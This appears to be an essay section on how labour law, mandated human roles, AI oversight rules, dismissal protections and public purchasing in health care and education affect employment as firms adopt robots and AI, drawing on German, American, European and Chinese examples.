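German law gives employees some influence over how employers introduce technology. Employees can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. The employer has to inform the council about planned technology, including AI, and needs its agreement for systems that can monitor employees. If the employer plans large job cuts, the council can usually negotiate compensation for the workers who leave.

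Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen and Oliver Schlenker combined records of robot adoption at German workplaces with social security data. Workplaces with a works council were about as likely to adopt robots as those without one, but fewer of their existing workers left when the robots arrived. Older workers benefited the most. Workplaces with councils also provided more training, and their productivity and profits grew more after they adopted robots.

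The retained workers therefore seem to have done useful work. But employees choose whether to elect a council, and councils are more common in large workplaces, which may have better managers or more money for training. The researchers also found that councils made less difference when workers were hard to replace, since employers then had their own reasons to keep them.

Works councils represent people who already have jobs, but earlier research on Germany by Dauth, Findeisen and others found that robots reduced manufacturing employment mainly by leading companies to hire fewer young people. A manufacturer can also expand in Poland or Slovakia, where German councils have no say. Councils best protect workers whose knowledge the company can't easily move.

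AI software is harder for a works council to control than a robot, because employees can start using it before anyone has planned its introduction. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop a company from letting its staff use ChatGPT through a web browser with their own accounts. The works council argued that it should have had a say, but the court disagreed, partly because the employer couldn't see how staff used those accounts and so couldn't use them for monitoring.

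### Jobs that the law requires

A law can require an employer to use a person for a task. New Jersey has banned drivers from filling their own petrol tanks since 1949, officially for safety. Oregon had a similar ban from 1951, though it later made exceptions for rural areas. In 2023 it allowed stations statewide to offer self-service at up to half of their pumps.

An attendant who earns $16 an hour and serves 20 cars an hour, each buying 12 gallons, adds about seven cents to the price of a gallon. Drivers in other states pump their own gas without obvious harm, so New Jersey's ban on self-service mostly requires attendants to be present for work that drivers could do. The ban does help people who can't easily fill a tank, and polls show that most New Jersey residents like the service. But if they valued it at more than seven cents a gallon, many stations would offer it without a law.

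Rules requiring petrol station attendants are easy to sustain because the stations can't move abroad. But technology can still make the attendants unnecessary. Drivers who switch to electric cars can charge them without an attendant, and the law does nothing to replace the lost jobs.

Some newer laws reserve decisions for people, rather than physical tasks. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified health professional to decide whether a health insurer may refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. An AI system can help but can't refuse treatment by itself. A similar law in Arizona took effect in July 2026.

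Whether such a rule creates useful work depends on how carefully the person considers each case. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months using an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process. The new laws require a qualified person to decide but set no minimum time for reviewing a case.

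Employers have a strong reason to make the review quick. The support worker in the earlier example costs $22 an hour and spends 15 minutes on a case. If a law required that worker to approve every answer an agent gave, a one-minute check would cost $0.37 and a ten-minute check would cost $3.67. The employer would need a fifteenth of its original staff for one-minute checks and two-thirds for ten-minute checks. It would choose the longer check only if it believed the extra nine minutes prevented expensive mistakes. A legal minimum review time could force it to pay for those minutes, but could not ensure that a bored reviewer used them to think about the answer.

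Illinois went further in August 2025 by banning AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions. Licensed professionals may still use it for administrative work, and violations carry fines of up to $10,000 each. The law reserves all of a therapist's main task for humans, so therapists do more than approve a machine's answers. It may also make therapy less available to people who can't afford a therapist. Acemoglu and colleagues note that studies of licensing generally find that it raises prices and has, at best, mixed effects on quality. People in Illinois can also still discuss their problems with a general-purpose chatbot whose developer doesn't offer it as therapy, so the law may do more to protect the professional title than to protect clients.

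The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits and override it. The Act doesn't say how many systems one person may oversee, so it guarantees a human role without ensuring that many people will hold it. It also covers foreign companies whose systems are used in the EU, which makes it harder to avoid by relocating. But competition can weaken a law before it takes effect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these requirements from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, partly to reduce the burden on European companies. Britain loosened its own restrictions on fully automated decisions in 2025, though people can still ask for a human to review significant ones.

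### Dismissals because of AI

Chinese labour law has given some workers more direct protection. In December 2025, the authorities in Beijing published the case of a man surnamed Liu, who had collected map data by hand until his employer automated the work and dismissed him. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a major change in objective circumstances, such as one caused by a natural disaster. The arbitrators decided that adopting AI didn't qualify, because the company had chosen to do it. They said the company should have tried to renegotiate the contract, retrain Liu or find him another job. In 2026 a court in Hangzhou ruled similarly for a worker whose employer dismissed him after he refused a job that paid 40 percent less.

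These rulings make employers bear some of the cost of replacing a worker, and the worker may move to useful work if the employer finds a suitable job. If it doesn't, it can usually pay compensation and eliminate the role. The rulings also don't oblige anyone to hire. An employer that expects to need fewer people in two years may offer short contracts, use contractors or leave vacancies unfilled, and an exporter can expand in a country with weaker protection. Because employers consider the expected cost of dismissal when they hire, strong protection meant to discourage automation may even encourage it.

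American states have done less. In October 2025 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. The bill would still have let employers dismiss people because AI could do their jobs. Since March 2025 New York has asked employers to say in official notices of mass layoffs whether automation was a reason. Early in 2026 Bloomberg reported that none of about 160 companies had said yes. Some may have had no layoffs caused by automation, but employers would have a much stronger reason to name another cause if a rule penalised them for dismissing workers because of AI.

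### Hospitals and schools

Governments can also create demand for assisted products by buying them. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest starting with health care and education, which employ many people to make decisions about individual patients and pupils. The United States spends about 18 percent of its national income on health care and 6 percent on education. Government insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion spent on health care in 2023, and public money covers 92 percent of school spending.

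Their main precedent is a 2009 law that paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records and later penalised those that hadn't. The share of hospitals with such records rose from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent in less than a decade. To estimate how much of this rise the law caused, Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared hospitals that were eligible for the payments with hospitals that weren't. Adoption sped up from 3 to 14 percentage points a year among eligible hospitals, but only from almost nothing to 3 among the others.

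The law was better at getting hospitals to buy computers than at getting them to buy good tools for doctors. In a 2016 study, Christine Sinsky and colleagues observed American doctors and found that they spent nearly two hours on records and desk work for every hour with patients. Some hospitals then hired scribes to type the notes, a new human role that existed largely because the software was badly suited to its users. A government that wants AI to assist nurses would have to pay for better care or less paperwork, not just for installing the software.

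The way a government pays hospitals can also encourage automation by accident. In 1983 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, stopped reimbursing hospitals for their labour costs and began paying a fixed amount per case, but for several years it still reimbursed part of their spending on equipment. Daron Acemoglu and Amy Finkelstein found that hospitals responded by using about 10 percent more capital relative to labour. Medicare could instead encourage new human roles, for instance by paying for care from nurses who use AI to do work that now requires a doctor. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend something like this. It would create roles for nurses partly by taking work from doctors, whose professional association has long opposed giving nurses more authority.

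Public buyers can influence invention as well as adoption. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite research by Finkelstein showing that policies to increase vaccination led companies to run more clinical trials of new vaccines. Research grants give the government much less influence over AI. Acemoglu and colleagues put federal spending on AI research at close to $3 billion a year between 2022 and 2024, which is less than three weeks of Anthropic's recent revenue.

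Trade threatens nursing and teaching jobs less than most, because nurses have to be near their patients and teachers usually have to be near their classes. Public budgets are a bigger threat. A school district that must cut spending may decide that an AI tutor lets each teacher supervise 60 pupils instead of 25. The government would then be cutting teaching jobs with a product it had paid for to assist teachers.
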